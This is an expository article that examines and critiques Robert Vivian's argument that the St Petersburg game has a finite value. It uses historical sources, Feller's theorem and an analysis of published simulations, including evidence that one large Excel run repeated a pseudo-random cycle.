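# Robert Vivian's claim that the St Petersburg game was never a paradox

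## The game, its infinite expected value and what Vivian claims

The St Petersburg game is a coin-flipping game with an infinite expected value (the average payout, weighted by probability), although hardly anyone would pay more than a few dollars to play it. Philosophers and economists have discussed this mismatch as a paradox since the eighteenth century. Robert W. Vivian, a professor of finance and insurance at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, argued in papers from 2003 to 2013 that the infinite figure is a mistake, that the game has a finite, modest value, and that there was never a paradox.

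### The rules and the standard calculation

A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first flip pays $1, on the second $2, on the third $4, and the prize keeps doubling, so heads on flip j pays 2^(j−1) dollars. These are Vivian's payouts. Many other authors start at $2, which doubles every figure.

Most games are short and pay little. Half of all games end on the first flip and pay $1. Vivian (2003) points out in *Solving Daniel Bernoulli's St Petersburg Paradox* that 93.75% of games pay $8 or less. A prize of $1,024 or more requires ten tails in a row, which happens about once in a thousand games.

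To find the expected value of a bet, one multiplies each possible payout by its probability and adds up the results. Historians usually credit the rule to Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat, who worked on gambling problems together in 1654, and Vivian calls the result the expected monetary value, or EMV. A plain coin bet that pays $1 for heads and nothing for tails has an expected value of 50 cents. For the St Petersburg game the sum goes like this:

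| First heads on flip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … | j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payout | $1 | $2 | $4 | $8 | … | $2^(j−1) |
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … | 1/2^j |
| Payout × probability | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 | … | $0.50 |

Each extra toss doubles the prize and halves its probability, so every possible length of game adds the same 50 cents to the expected value. The first 20 lengths add up to $10 and the first 2,000 to $1,000, and the sum eventually passes any finite number. The expected value is infinite only in this sense. Every prize is finite, and *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Martin Peterson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that some people would rather say that the sum approaches infinity than that it is infinite.

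Peterson reports a second argument for the same answer, from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Harris Nover. It uses truncated games, which stop after a fixed number of flips and pay nothing if heads has not come up by then. A game limited to ten flips is worth $5, and one limited to twenty is worth $10. However the coin falls, the full game pays at least as much as any truncated game, so it can't be worth less than any of them, and their values have no upper bound. The argument is about a single play, not repeated play, which matters for what Vivian says later.

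A sample average is the total paid out in the games actually played, divided by their number, and it can differ from the expected value. Ten plays of the plain coin bet average exactly 50 cents only about a quarter of the time, and a hundred plays do so only about 8% of the time. But the average tends to get closer to 50 cents with more plays. It usually lies between 40 and 60 cents after a hundred plays, and between 49 and 51 after ten thousand. This follows from the law of large numbers, the theorem that sample averages settle on the expected value when that value is finite.

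The average prize in the St Petersburg game does not settle on a finite value as more games are played. Any batch of games has a finite average, because every game pays a finite prize, but the average tends to rise slowly as the batch grows and includes rarer, larger prizes. Vivian agrees that the law of large numbers does not apply to the game.

The median is one measure of a game's typical payout: the value that the payout is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. One St Petersburg game pays $1 half the time and $2 or more the other half, so any figure between $1 and $2 is a median, even though the expected value is infinite.

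### How the game became a paradox

The Swiss mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli raised the problem in a letter of 9 September 1713 to Pierre Rémond de Montmort, a French mathematician who had written a book on games of chance. In Nicolas's version, the player rolls a die until a six comes up. He proposed several schedules of rising prizes, among them 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Montmort answered that such problems were not difficult and that one only had to sum the series, but he never summed it. Nicolas wrote back in February 1714 that the sum was infinite. In 1728 Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, replaced the die with a coin, which gave the game its present form.

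The name comes from the journal of the Imperial Academy of Sciences in St Petersburg, where Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published a paper on the game in 1738. Daniel accepted the infinite sum but rejected the idea that people should judge a gamble by its expected value in money. He argued that an extra dollar is worth less to a person in inverse proportion to their wealth, which makes the usefulness of money (later called its utility) a logarithm of the amount. Averaging logarithms instead of dollars gives small, finite answers. Vivian (2013), in *Ending the myth of the St Petersburg paradox*, gives them as $2 for a player with no money, $3 for one who has $10 and $6 for one who has $1,000.

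Vivian takes his definition of the paradox from Isaac Todhunter's 1865 history of probability, where the problem is that "the mathematical theory is apparently directly opposed to the dictates of common ...". This is looser than a logician's definition, which requires a contradiction. Peterson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, grants that nobody derives a contradiction from the game, so it is not a paradox in the strict sense. He says it looks instead like a counterexample to the principle that a rational person maximises expected value. If Vivian meant only that the game produces no contradiction, his claim could be true but uninteresting. He makes the stronger claim that the mathematics and common sense agree once somebody does the mathematics properly.

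The usual responses don't go that far. One is diminishing utility, which was Daniel Bernoulli's answer and, in a slightly different form, Cramer's. Its well-known weakness, which the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934, is that the infinite value comes back if the prizes grow fast enough to make up for the shrinking usefulness of money. Another response is that utility has an upper bound. Cramer said that a prize beyond 10 or 20 million coins would give him no more pleasure than that amount. If the ceiling is 2^24 coins, about 16.8 million, the game's expected value is 13 coins: half a coin for each of the first 24 possible game lengths, plus one coin for all longer games combined. A third response is that no bank has enough money to pay every possible prize, which is why the philosopher Richard Jeffrey called anyone who offers the game a liar. A limit on the bank's funds caps the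 prizes in dollars, and the arithmetic is the same as Cramer's.

All three accept that the idealised game has an infinite expected value in money. The first two sum something other than money, and the third changes the game into one that a real bank could run. Peterson says that many scholars take the game's value to be finite, but they do so for reasons of these kinds or because they think a sensible person ignores very small probabilities. Vivian instead objects to the sum itself.

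### Three claims

Vivian makes three claims, and they don't stand or fall together.

Vivian's first claim is that the infinite value is correct only if someone plays infinitely many games. In the 2003 paper, whose subtitle calls the paradox one "which is not and never was", he complains that the usual story compares apples with pears. It lets the player (Paul, by tradition) play once but holds him to an infinite price per game, which would be right only if he could play for ever. For a finite number of games, Vivian calculates a modest figure that rises slowly with the number of games.

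In an endnote to the same paper, Vivian defines the EMV as the average payout over M plays and adds that this implicitly requires M to be large. On that definition, it is natural to ask how large M is, and an infinite expected value looks like a special case. But the sum in the table above uses only the payouts and their probabilities, not M, so it gives the same result for one game as for a million. Vivian starts from that sum in the 2013 paper, where he calls the infinite result a long-standing mathematical error, though he allows in a postscript that it holds for an infinite number of games. It's hard to see how the result can be a mathematical error and also hold for endless play. If it is the right answer to a question about endless play, Vivian can object only that people have used it to answer a different question.

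His second claim is that simulations confirm a finite value. Russon and Chang ran the game on a computer in 1992 and found that the averages did not fit their theory. Vivian (2004), in *Simulating Daniel Bernoulli's St. Petersburg game*, derived the theoretical outcomes differently, ran the games again and reported that the results agreed with the theory. The 2013 paper adds larger runs.

The third claim is that this finite value is close to what people offer to pay to play. If so, Paul is being rational, and we don't need utility theory to explain his caution. This is the claim that removes the paradox in Todhunter's sense, but it fits awkwardly with Vivian's other work, as his paper on a related game shows.

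The game comes from the economist Pavlo Blavatskyy. An urn holds one white ball and one black one. A player draws a ball, wins $1 if it is white, puts it back, adds another black ball, and repeats this forever. The expected winnings after n draws are 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n+1), which has no upper limit but grows so slowly that 10^15 draws bring it to only about $34. Blavatskyy estimated that people would pay under $10 for that many draws. Vivian (2009), in *Considering the Harmonic Sequence “Paradox”*, replied that a game without an end is not a game, and that only a novice would offer $10 for something worth $34. He argued that novices can't work out the value of complicated gambles, so one should find it by simulation rather than by asking them to guess. That is reasonable, but if a low offer shows little about what a gamble is worth, the low offers for the St Petersburg game can't do much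 to support Vivian's finite value either.

Todhunter's definition causes a different difficulty with the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek proposed in 2004. The player wins if the first heads comes on an odd-numbered flip and loses if it comes on an even-numbered one, with stakes that make the terms of the expected-value sum 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Added in that order, the terms come to about 0.69, but another order gives half as much, and any total can be produced by some order. Vivian (2006), in *Considering the Pasadena “Paradox”*, argued from theory and from simulation that the game leads to no paradox, "let alone in the St Petersburg game sense". He may be right about that sense, but Nover and Hájek's worry is that the game has no definite expected value, which a comparison between a calculated price and common sense doesn't address.

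### Watching the gamblers or watching the game

Vivian developed the 2013 paper from a lecture he gave to the university's Senate on 15 May 2012. The paper adds an argument about scientific method, meant to explain how so many able people could have missed the error and why belief in a paradox will now die out.

Vivian begins with Francis Bacon, who in 1620 rejected Aristotle's reliance on deduction and held that knowledge of nature has to come from observing it. By 1713, on this account, a new theory such as the expected value rule had to be tested by observation. There was nothing to observe about the St Petersburg game itself, so the Bernoullis could only look at the gamblers. Daniel saw that people would not pay large sums, concluded that "the rule must be discarded", and then declared that his own theory of utility agreed perfectly with experience. Vivian objects that this experience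 was of human behaviour, which is not evidence about the payouts. He also thinks nobody considered that the gamblers may have been right and the calculation wrong. He adds that it is unclear how Daniel knew what people would pay, because experiments on the question are quite recent.

Vivian says that computers now let anyone watch the game itself. He compares the situation to the one Copernicus faced, when nearly everyone believed that the sun went round the earth and thought they had good reasons. Observation ended that belief, and Vivian expects it to end belief in the paradox too. He thinks that if the Bernoullis had owned a computer, the paradox "would never have seen the light of day".

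The historical argument is weaker than it looks, because the game can be played without a computer. Vivian reports in the postscript to the same paper that the French naturalist Buffon, who published the results in 1777, hired a child to play it 2,048 times. Daniel Bernoulli could have done the same. The comparison with Copernicus has a more serious problem. Observation can decide between two theories only where they lead us to expect different results, and someone who accepts the infinite expected value also expects every finite run of games to have a finite average, usually a small one. Vivian reads the infinite value as a forecast of enormous averages, which the standard theory does not make, and then notes that such averages never occur.

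The point about the gamblers is better. A gap between a calculation and what people do can mean that the calculation is wrong, so this one was worth rechecking.

Few people have replied to Vivian in print. Crossref, an index of citations between academic publications, lists no works that cite the 2003 paper or the Pasadena paper. The only work it lists as citing the 2013 paper is a 2014 study of life annuities by Rajaram Gana. Crossref misses many citations, so there may be others, but Peterson's long bibliography doesn't include Vivian either.

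## The calculation for a finite number of games

Vivian gets his finite value by starting from a batch of games instead of a single one. He lets somebody play M = 2^k games and assumes that they divide exactly as the probabilities suggest, so that half end on the first flip, a quarter on the second, and so on. A batch of eight (k = 3) shows how it works:

| First heads on flip | Games | Payout each | Added to the average of the eight |
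|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | $1 | $0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | $2 | $0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | $4 | $0.50 |
| 4 or later | 1 | $8 or more | $1 or more |

The first seven games pay a total of $12, or $1.50 per game averaged over all eight. The eighth game lasts beyond the third flip. With probability 1/2 it ends on the fourth flip and pays $8, which raises the average to $2.50. With probability 1/4 it ends on the fifth and pays $16, which raises the average to $3.50. With probability 1/8 it ends on the sixth and pays $32, which raises the average to $5.50, and so on.

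Any other k works the same way. For each flip j up to k, 2^(k−j) games pay 2^(j−1) dollars each, which adds 50 cents to the average over 2^k games. The k flips together add k/2 dollars, with one game left over. Vivian writes the value of 2^k games as k/2 + λ, where λ, the leftover game's contribution, is 1, 2, 4, 8 … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 …. The lowest possible value is therefore k/2 + 1. He adds that the value is about k/2 + 8 "for all practical purposes", because the leftover game adds $8 or less 93.75% of the time. For 2^20 games, a little over a million, this gives a range from $11 to $18.

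This is the 2003 version. In the 2013 paper, Vivian moves the first dollar of λ into the main term. He lists the new λ as 0, 2, 4 and so on, but the values that fit his own table are 0, 1, 3 and 7. He also reports in that paper that the mathematician R. E. Moritz reached k/2 in 1923 but left out the last game. By Moritz's formula, an average of $18 takes 2^36 games, more than the number of seconds in the Christian era up to 1923.

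### Menger's footnote

Vivian traces the infinite answer to a slip in Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 paper. Bernoulli wrote that the number of cases is infinite and that the game ends at the first throw in half of them, at the second in a quarter, and so on. Karl Menger, the technical consultant for the 1954 English translation, objected in a footnote that with infinitely many cases "it is impossible to speak about one half of the cases". Vivian thinks Menger missed the significance of his own objection. If M can't be infinite, the sum stops after about k terms.

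Menger was right about the wording, but Bernoulli's cases are the ways one gamble can turn out, not separate games. His paper, in English *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, opens with the accepted rule for expected values, which is to break the possible outcomes of a gamble into equally likely cases, add up the gains and divide by the number of cases. For example, three flips of a coin can go eight ways. Four start with heads, two have the first heads on the second flip, one has it on the third and one has no heads.

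That is the division in the table above, and it is exact for possible sequences. Vivian applies it to eight games actually played, where it holds only on average. The change is visible in an endnote to the 2003 paper, where Vivian describes Bernoulli as "saying an infinite number of games are played". A modern calculation avoids Menger's objection without choosing any M by replacing "half of the cases" with "probability one half", which makes sense for a single flip.

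Vivian also objects that the standard sum eventually multiplies an infinite payout by a probability of zero, a product with no definite value. But every term in the sum multiplies a finite prize by a probability above zero.

### Why the expected average is still infinite

Vivian writes that the game has "a series of possible EMVs", each with its own probability. But an expected value is a single number, so he is describing possible values of the sample average, which has its own expected value. The k/2 part of the average is fixed, and the expected value of the λ part is 1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 4 × 1/8 and so on. Each term is 50 cents and the terms never end, so the sum is infinite.

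So λ is the original game. Vivian notices this and calls the series beyond flip k "once again the same series as for a single game". He then values it at about $8, arguing that a reasonable man would pay roughly that for one game. His finite answer therefore depends on replacing the only infinite part of the calculation with an estimate of what a sensible person would offer. For a single game, k is 0 and the $8 is the whole answer. This weakens his third claim, that the calculated value agrees with what people offer, because he has put a reasonable offer into the calculation.

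Vivian's 2013 paper suggests how he came to treat the result as an expected value. He starts with ordinary coin bets, whose averages are distributed symmetrically, with a peak at the expected value. He then finds the peak of the St Petersburg averages at k/2 + 1 and labels it µ, the symbol he used for the expected value of the coin bets. But the distribution of the St Petersburg averages has a long tail on the high side, so its peak is not at the expected value.

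The expected average is infinite for every M, and one can show this without assuming that the games divide exactly. For any level L, such as $100, one prize of at least M × L dollars is enough to bring the average of M games to L or more. A single game pays x dollars or more with a probability between 1/(2x) and 1/x, depending on where x falls between two powers of two. Each game therefore has a chance between 1/(2ML) and 1/(ML) of paying such a prize. Over M games, the M cancels, and the chance that at least one pays such a prize is roughly between 1/(2L) and 1/L. Ten games and ten billion games have about the same chance, between half a percent and one percent, of averaging $100 or more because of a single prize.

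These chances fall too slowly for the average to have a finite expected value. The expected value of an average that can't be negative is the area under the curve that shows the chance of reaching each level. Between L and 2L that chance is at least about 1/(4L), and the stretch is L dollars wide, so it adds at least about 25 cents. The stretch from 2L to 4L adds at least about 25 cents too, and so on without end, so the area is infinite. A quicker proof is that the expected total of M games is M times the expected value of one game, so dividing it by M gives the expected value of one game, which is infinite.

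In one endnote to the 2003 paper, Vivian also treats the exact halving as certain, saying that all but one of the 2^k games must end by flip k. In two others, he concedes that the counts are only probable and that a simulation may have no games or more than one left over. He is right to concede this, because two games both end on the first flip one time in four. Their average is then $1, below his stated minimum of $1.50, as happened in one of his own runs.

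In a batch of eight games, the exact split in the table occurs only about 5% of the time. No game lasts beyond the third flip in 34% of batches, exactly one does in 39%, and two or more do in the rest. The average falls below Vivian's minimum of $2.50 about 42% of the time. So he is wrong to assure a casino owner that a million games are certain to average at least $11.

Menger's other point, about prizes that grow faster, is also a problem for the method. Vivian answers in an endnote that the size of the later prizes doesn't matter, because by then no games are left to win them. But suppose the prizes quadruple, from $1 to $4 to $16. Under his own division, games of each successive length add 50 cents, $1, $2, $4 and so on to the average. For 2^20 games that comes to more than $524,000 a game, before counting the leftover game. Half of these games still pay $1, and three-quarters pay $4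 or less. It's hard to imagine many people offering half a million dollars a game, even for a million plays, so the calculation can conflict with common sense even when the number of games is finite.

### Feller's theorem

Vivian is right that the typical average rises slowly with the number of games, by about 50 cents each time the number doubles. The mathematician William Feller proved a precise version in 1945. Barbara Swart of the University of South Africa replied to Vivian in the journal that had published his papers, and Swart (2016), in *Fair Pricing, and Pricing Paradoxes*, states Feller's result for a game whose prizes start at $2. With Vivian's payouts, it is that the average of 2^k games, divided by k/2, tends to 1 in probability. (Swart overlooks the difference in payouts when she compares one of Vivian's simulated averages, $6.84 for 1,024 games, with a theoretical 10. The matching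 figure is 5.)

"In probability" means that for any margin, say 10%, the chance that the average misses k/2 by more than that margin approaches zero as the number of games grows. But the number of games needed is enormous. On Vivian's idealised split, a leftover game that adds $8 to the average of a million games puts it 80% above k/2. For the same $8 to make a difference of less than 10%, k has to exceed 160, which requires more than 2^160 games, and nobody will ever play that many.

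Convergence in probability means that the average is rarely far from k/2 when M is large, but it does not limit how large the rare exceptions can be. They can be so large that the expected average is infinite for every M, so Feller's theorem is compatible with the infinite expected value. The theorem also does not guarantee that one player's running average will stay near k/2. The chance that game number n pays more than 100 × n × log2(n) dollars is roughly one in that amount. The sum of these chances over an endless run is infinite, and the games are independent, so such prizes are certain to keep occurring. Each one raises the running average far above k/2.

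Swart calls the result weak because the convergence is only in probability. She also points out that the formula gives a price of zero for a single game, which no bank would accept. The theorem concerns large numbers of games, so this isn't a fault in it, but it does mean that the theorem gives no price for Paul's one play.

Feller put the word "fair" in quotation marks in his title. His abstract of the note (1946) describes a game that is fair in the usual sense, because the expected loss is zero, but in which the probability that the player is behind after n rounds tends to one. For the St Petersburg game he uses another sense: one can set the entrance fees so that the probable gain or loss is small compared with the total fees. It can still be large in dollars. If a seller charges k/2 for each of a million games and the average comes out $1 higher, the seller loses about a million dollars.

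Vivian quotes Feller as concluding, "instead of a paradox", that the price should vary with the number of trials. This supports one of Vivian's points, and both men reject the word "paradox". But Feller's fee isn't an expected value. He needed a second sense of "fair" because the first, a fee equal to the expected value, gives no finite fee for this game. His fee is useful when the expected value is infinite, but it doesn't show an error in the sum.

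### One play or many

Vivian expects some readers to answer that an expected value is the average over infinitely many games. He accepts that the value is then infinite "by definition", but repeats his complaint that nobody should judge one play by the average of infinitely many, because that compares apples with pears.

Considering only a finite number of games would be a good reply if the infinite value came from endless play, but the expected value of a single game is already infinite. Vivian also argues that giving one game an infinite value means ignoring the small prizes that Paul will probably win. But the sum includes all of those prizes, and the $1 prize contributes as much to it as any other.

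Vivian is more convincing when he says that the expected value is of little use to someone who plays only once. He cites the French economist Maurice Allais, who held that the rule of mathematical expectation can't be a rational principle for a single game. This is a respectable view, but it is an objection to using expected value to make decisions, not to the calculation itself. Daniel Bernoulli also rejected the rule, and Vivian set out to show that Bernoulli didn't need to.

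In *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox*, the physicist V. I. Yukalov (2021) objects that by considering repeated play, Vivian has replaced one game with another, in which the original difficulty returns. The value per game still grows without limit as the number of games N grows, so someone who picks the batch with the largest expected value must pick an endless one, while the amount that real people will pay stays finite. Yukalov blames the rule of always choosing the largest expected value, and proposes a theory in which people's choices are partly random.

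Yukalov slightly misstates Vivian's value as 1 + log2(N). Yukalov's prizes start at 2, so Vivian's minimum of k/2 + 1 should become k + 2, but Yukalov has k + 1. For eight games, that gives 4 instead of 5. He also drops the rest of the leftover term. These errors don't weaken his objection, and he even concedes more than he has to by saying that the expected average climbs towards infinity as N grows, when it is already infinite at N = 1. Vivian could answer Yukalov's version by saying that nobody can buy an endless batch, but that wouldn't answer the objection that a single game has infinite value.

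### The Pasadena and harmonic games

Vivian's method does better with the Pasadena game from Nover and Hájek's *Vexing expectations*, where the total depends on the order in which the terms are added. In *Considering the Pasadena "Paradox"*, Vivian relies partly on simulation, in which he fixes a number of games and averages their results. In that part of his case, he takes the same step as he did in 2003.

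When 2^k games divide exactly, the first k lengths contribute the first k terms in their original order, and their total approaches 69 cents as k grows. The leftover game shifts the average by 2/(k+1) dollars half the time and by 4/(k+2) dollars a quarter of the time. For a million games, these shifts are about 10 and 18 cents. They shrink as k grows, while the corresponding shifts in the St Petersburg game stay at $1 and $2. The averages therefore converge in probability to about 69 cents.

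The philosopher Kenny Easwaran called such a figure a "weak expectation" in 2008 and proposed it as the value of a single play. Alexander (2011) replied in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, using a modified game to argue that a weak expectation may be a very poor measure of what one play is worth. The criticism applies equally to anyone who prices one play by simulating many. Vivian noted in 2009 that T. L. Fine had also found no paradox in these gambles, though for different reasons. The economics index RePEc lists one work that cites Vivian's Pasadena paper, which is his own paper on the harmonic game.

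Vivian treats the harmonic game, Blavatskyy's urn with one white ball and an increasing number of black ones, differently. He limits the number of draws within one game to n and calculates expected winnings of about ln(n) − 0.42 dollars, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 10^43 draws that is $98.59. This is a true expected value, with no leftover term to assign a value to, but it is for a shortened game, whereas fixing the number of St Petersburg games leaves each game at its full length.

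Vivian is also right that Blavatskyy's urn has an infinite value only if play is infinite. He compares it to a game that pays a dollar for every head in an endless series of flips, where nobody would find an infinite total surprising. In the same paper he says that the St Petersburg game is not infinitely long, since it stops at the first heads. It lasts two flips on average, yet its expected value is infinite.

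## The simulations

Vivian's second claim is that simulations support his finite value. People have recorded results of the game since the eighteenth century, and he is right that the averages are always finite and usually small. The useful evidence is how large the averages are and how they change with the number of games.

### Buffon's child and later players

The child whom Buffon hired flipped a coin 4,040 times to complete 2,048 games. The economist Ruggero Paladini (2017), in *Il paradosso di S. Pietroburgo, una rassegna*, gives the results:

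| First heads on flip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 1,061 | 494 | 232 | 137 | 56 | 29 | 25 | 8 | 6 |

With prizes that start at $1, these games pay a total of $10,057, an average of $4.91 per game. Authors who start the prizes at $2 give the same average as $9.82.

Buffon's average was fairly low. None of his games went past the ninth flip, which happens in only about 2% of batches this large. Klyve and Lauren repeated the experiment on a computer in *An Empirical Approach to the St. Petersburg Paradox* (2011). Paladini reports that they simulated a million batches of 2,048 games and that only 9.06% averaged less than $5. They wondered whether Buffon or the child had cheated, perhaps by leaving out one long game as unrepresentative. A single game with the first heads on flip 14 would have paid $8,192 and added $4 to the average of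 2,048 games.

The British mathematician Augustus De Morgan added 2,048 games in 1847. According to Vivian, the combined 4,096 games averaged $15.40, but he doesn't say whether this assumes prizes starting at $1 or $2. If they start at $1, De Morgan's games alone averaged about $26. If they start at $2, his games averaged about $10.50 when converted to Vivian's payouts. Either way, De Morgan's games paid at least twice as much on average as Buffon's.

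In 1923, Moritz compared these results with his formula, k/2 for 2^k games. He noticed that the averages rose with the number of games and concluded that a player with enough time could reach any average. He also called the infinite value meaningless, which Vivian considers too extreme. But Moritz's first conclusion follows from an infinite expected value, which implies that the average eventually passes any given figure and stays above it.

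Computers made longer runs easy. Ceasar simulated between 100 and 20,000 games in 1984 and got modest averages that rose with the number of games. He compared them with Daniel Bernoulli's and Cramer's utility answers, found a wide gap, and offered little theory. In 1992, Russon and Chang got averages far from the traditional value and proposed using a "practical average" instead. In his 2004 reply, Vivian replaced the traditional value with his own formula for a finite number of games.

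Klyve and Lauren also ran single batches of different sizes. Their prizes start at $2, so the averages below are half of those that Paladini (2020), in *Is there a fair price in St. Petersburg repeated games?*, lists:

| Games | Average | k/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $3.90 | $4.98 |
| 2,048 | $9.35 | $5.50 |
| 5,000 | $7.75 | $6.14 |
| 10,000 | $7.47 | $6.64 |
| 50,000 | $7.80 | $7.80 |
| 100,000 | $10.58 | $8.30 |
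| 500,000 | $9.73 | $9.47 |
| 1,000,000 | $12.85 | $9.97 |

The averages rise, but unevenly. The batch of 2,048 games did better than the batch of 50,000.

When Klyve and Lauren plotted their million batches of 2,048 games, the graph looked like a comb, with sharp peaks and empty stretches. Vivian says they admitted they couldn't explain it, but Paladini reports that they explained the peaks as the effect of single long games. A game that ends on flip 16 pays $32,768 and adds $16 to the average. The other 2,047 games usually average about $5, so results cluster around $21. If the long game lasts one more flip, they cluster around $37. These jumps in the average are the values of Vivian's leftover term, so he could have cited the graph in his favour.

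### Vivian's 21 runs

In an endnote to the 2003 paper, Vivian says he simulated the game "millions upon millions of times" and that every game ended. A colleague ran it a billion times with the same result. This is also expected on the standard view, which gives an endless game a probability of zero.

The 2013 paper has the fuller results. Vivian reports 21 runs, each with twice as many games as the one before, for a total of 2,097,151 games:

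| Games | Average | k/2 + 1 | Games | Average | k/2 + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $1.00 | 2,048 | $6.90 | $6.50 |
| 2 | $1.00 | $1.50 | 4,096 | $6.26 | $7.00 |
| 4 | $3.00 | $2.00 | 8,192 | $6.40 | $7.50 |
| 8 | $5.50 | $2.50 | 16,384 | $6.89 | $8.00 |
| 16 | $1.94 | $3.00 | 32,768 | $9.59 | $8.50 |
| 32 | $3.19 | $3.50 | 65,536 | $7.93 | $9.00 |
| 64 | $5.20 | $4.00 | 131,072 | $10.55 | $9.50 |
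| 128 | $4.62 | $4.50 | 262,144 | $9.35 | $10.00 |
| 256 | $4.22 | $5.00 | 524,288 | $11.41 | $10.50 |
| 512 | $8.10 | $5.50 | 1,048,576 | $11.24 | $11.00 |
| 1,024 | $6.84 | $6.00 | | | |

Vivian concludes that the results are consistent with his formula, but that depends on which version of the formula he means. Nine of the 21 averages are below k/2 + 1, which he called the lowest possible value in 2003. In 2013 he called the same figure a 50 per cent confidence level, which suggests that about half of all averages should fall below it. The results fit this second reading well, but Vivian doesn't mention that he no longer treats the figure as a minimum.

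Eden Foley, at Northern Kentucky University, simulated about 65 billion games in batches of up to 32,768. For prizes that start at $2, Foley found that the median of the batch averages is about log2(M) + 2.53, where M is the number of games in a batch. With Vivian's payouts this comes to about k/2 + 1.27, which is 27 cents above Vivian's figure of k/2 + 1. In theory, about 44% of large batches average less than Vivian's figure, so nine out of 21 is close to the expected share.

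Paladini tested Foley's formula on 20 batch sizes between 16 and 65,536 games. For each size, he simulated 100 batches and took the median of their averages. He did this 15 times, then averaged the middle three medians. Every result was within 18 cents of the formula when converted to Vivian's payouts. One published median differs by more. Klyve and Lauren's figure for 2,048 games, as quoted by Paladini, is $6.32 on these payouts, while Foley's formula gives $6.77.

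Vivian's k/2 + 1 is a fair approximation to the median average payout. It is therefore a reasonable estimate of what a batch of games will typically pay, but it isn't an expected value.

### Why small averages don't count against an infinite expected value

The last column of Vivian's table lists $1,000,000 for every run, as a stand-in for Bernoulli's infinite value. Since none of the runs came close to it, Vivian dismisses such averages as something that "simply is not observed in nature".

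Under the standard theory, very large averages are unlikely in these simulations. The chance that a single prize lifts a run's average to $1 million is about one in a million, however many games the run contains, and about one in 50,000 across all 21 runs. Even a prize large enough to add $128 to the average turns up in only about one run in 128, so there was about an 85% chance that none of the 21 runs would contain one.

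The typical average over 2^k games is about k/2 dollars, so it would take about 2^2,000,000 games for $1 million to be a typical average. That number has about 600,000 digits. Vivian and the people he disagrees with therefore forecast the same results for any run that a computer could complete, so the results can't support one side over the other.

The simulations do count against a different idea, that the game has a fixed, modest expected value such as $5. If it did, the law of large numbers would apply and the averages would level off near that value. Vivian's averages keep rising, from $1 to more than $11, as he points out himself. EconPort, a teaching website on experimental economics, describes a 2003 simulation by Hinners-Tobrägel in which the average was €2.10 for ten games, €5.80 for 1,000 and €13.70 for 2,500. The prizes must have started at €1, because ten games averaging €2.10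 pay €21, an odd total. EconPort says the averages change because the expected value is infinite.

A rising average doesn't prove that the expected value is infinite either. A version of the game that stops after 40 flips has an expected value of $20, but two million plays of it would almost certainly give the same results as the full game, because games longer than 40 flips are so rare. The infinite value follows from the rules, which set no limit on the number of flips.

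### The run of 268 million games

Vivian adds one much larger run of 268,435,456 games, which is 2^28, although he writes 2^26. The average was $17.02, compared with the $15 given by k/2 + 1, and he concludes that observation and theory agree.

Vivian's detailed results suggest that the program didn't play that many different games. The following check is this reference's own. Vivian lists how many games ended on each flip, and every count is a multiple of 32, from 134,217,760 games on the first flip and 67,108,768 on the second down to 32 on the 26th. With random flips, the chance that even the first ten counts would all be multiples of 32 is about one in 10^15. But playing 8,388,608 (2^23) games and then repeating the same games until they had come up 32 times would produce exactly this pattern.

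The number of flips supports the same conclusion. Dividing the counts by 32 gives a total of 16,777,216 flips, which is exactly 2^24. A random set of 8,388,608 games would take about that many flips, but the total would typically differ from 2^24 by a few thousand.

The likely cause is the source of the random numbers. Richard J. Vivian wrote the program in Microsoft Excel 2010, and people often write such programs in Visual Basic, whose Rnd function generates random numbers. According to Microsoft's *How Visual Basic Generates Pseudo-Random Numbers for the RND Function*, Rnd multiplies the previous number by 1,140,671,485, adds 12,820,163, and keeps the remainder after division by 2^24. It then divides this remainder by 2^24 to get a number between 0 and 1.

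Each number depends only on the one before, and there are only 2^24 possible numbers, so the sequence must repeat. With these constants, it goes through every number once before repeating. If a program uses one number per flip and counts the lower half as heads, each cycle contains exactly 2^23 heads. Every game ends at its first head, so each cycle contains 2^23 games, and 2^28 games take exactly 32 cycles.

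Vivian doesn't name the function his program used, so Rnd is an inference. Microsoft's note covers versions of Visual Basic up to 6.0 and doesn't mention Excel 2010. But the match with the counts is hard to explain if the program didn't use Rnd.

If the inference is right, the program would have returned the same $17.02 after every complete cycle. The longest game in the cycle lasts 26 flips and pays $33,554,432. The program was in effect simulating a different game, with a maximum prize and a finite expected value of $17.02.

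The large run therefore provides no more information than one run of 8.4 million games, for which k/2 + 1 is $12.50. Most of the average's excess over that figure comes from the single 26-flip game, which adds $4. Paladini noted that 32 games had ended on the 26th flip, where one would expect four, and none on the 25th, and he called the cluster anomalous. It is a result of the repetition, which counted one game 32 times.

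Klyve and Lauren's program may have had a similar limit. Paladini quotes a mean of $9.80, on Vivian's payouts, for their batches of 2,048 games. A million such batches contain about two billion games, which should average about $15 or more. Unless the mean comes from far fewer batches, something kept the longest games out.

Vivian knew that researchers had found faults in Excel's random numbers. He cites a 2010 paper by Leo Knüsel for the view that Excel 2010 had corrected them, and adds that any remaining limits are not critical, because the simulations only have to validate the theory and they do. He is right about the 21 smaller runs. They need about 4.2 million flips in all, a quarter of the generator's cycle, so its repetition doesn't affect them. He is wrong about the large run, where 31 of every 32 games add no information. His reasoning is also circular, because he trusts the generator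 on the grounds that its results agree with the theory, and then uses those results to support the theory. He counted the large run as agreement too, even though it repeats, which shows the danger of reasoning this way.

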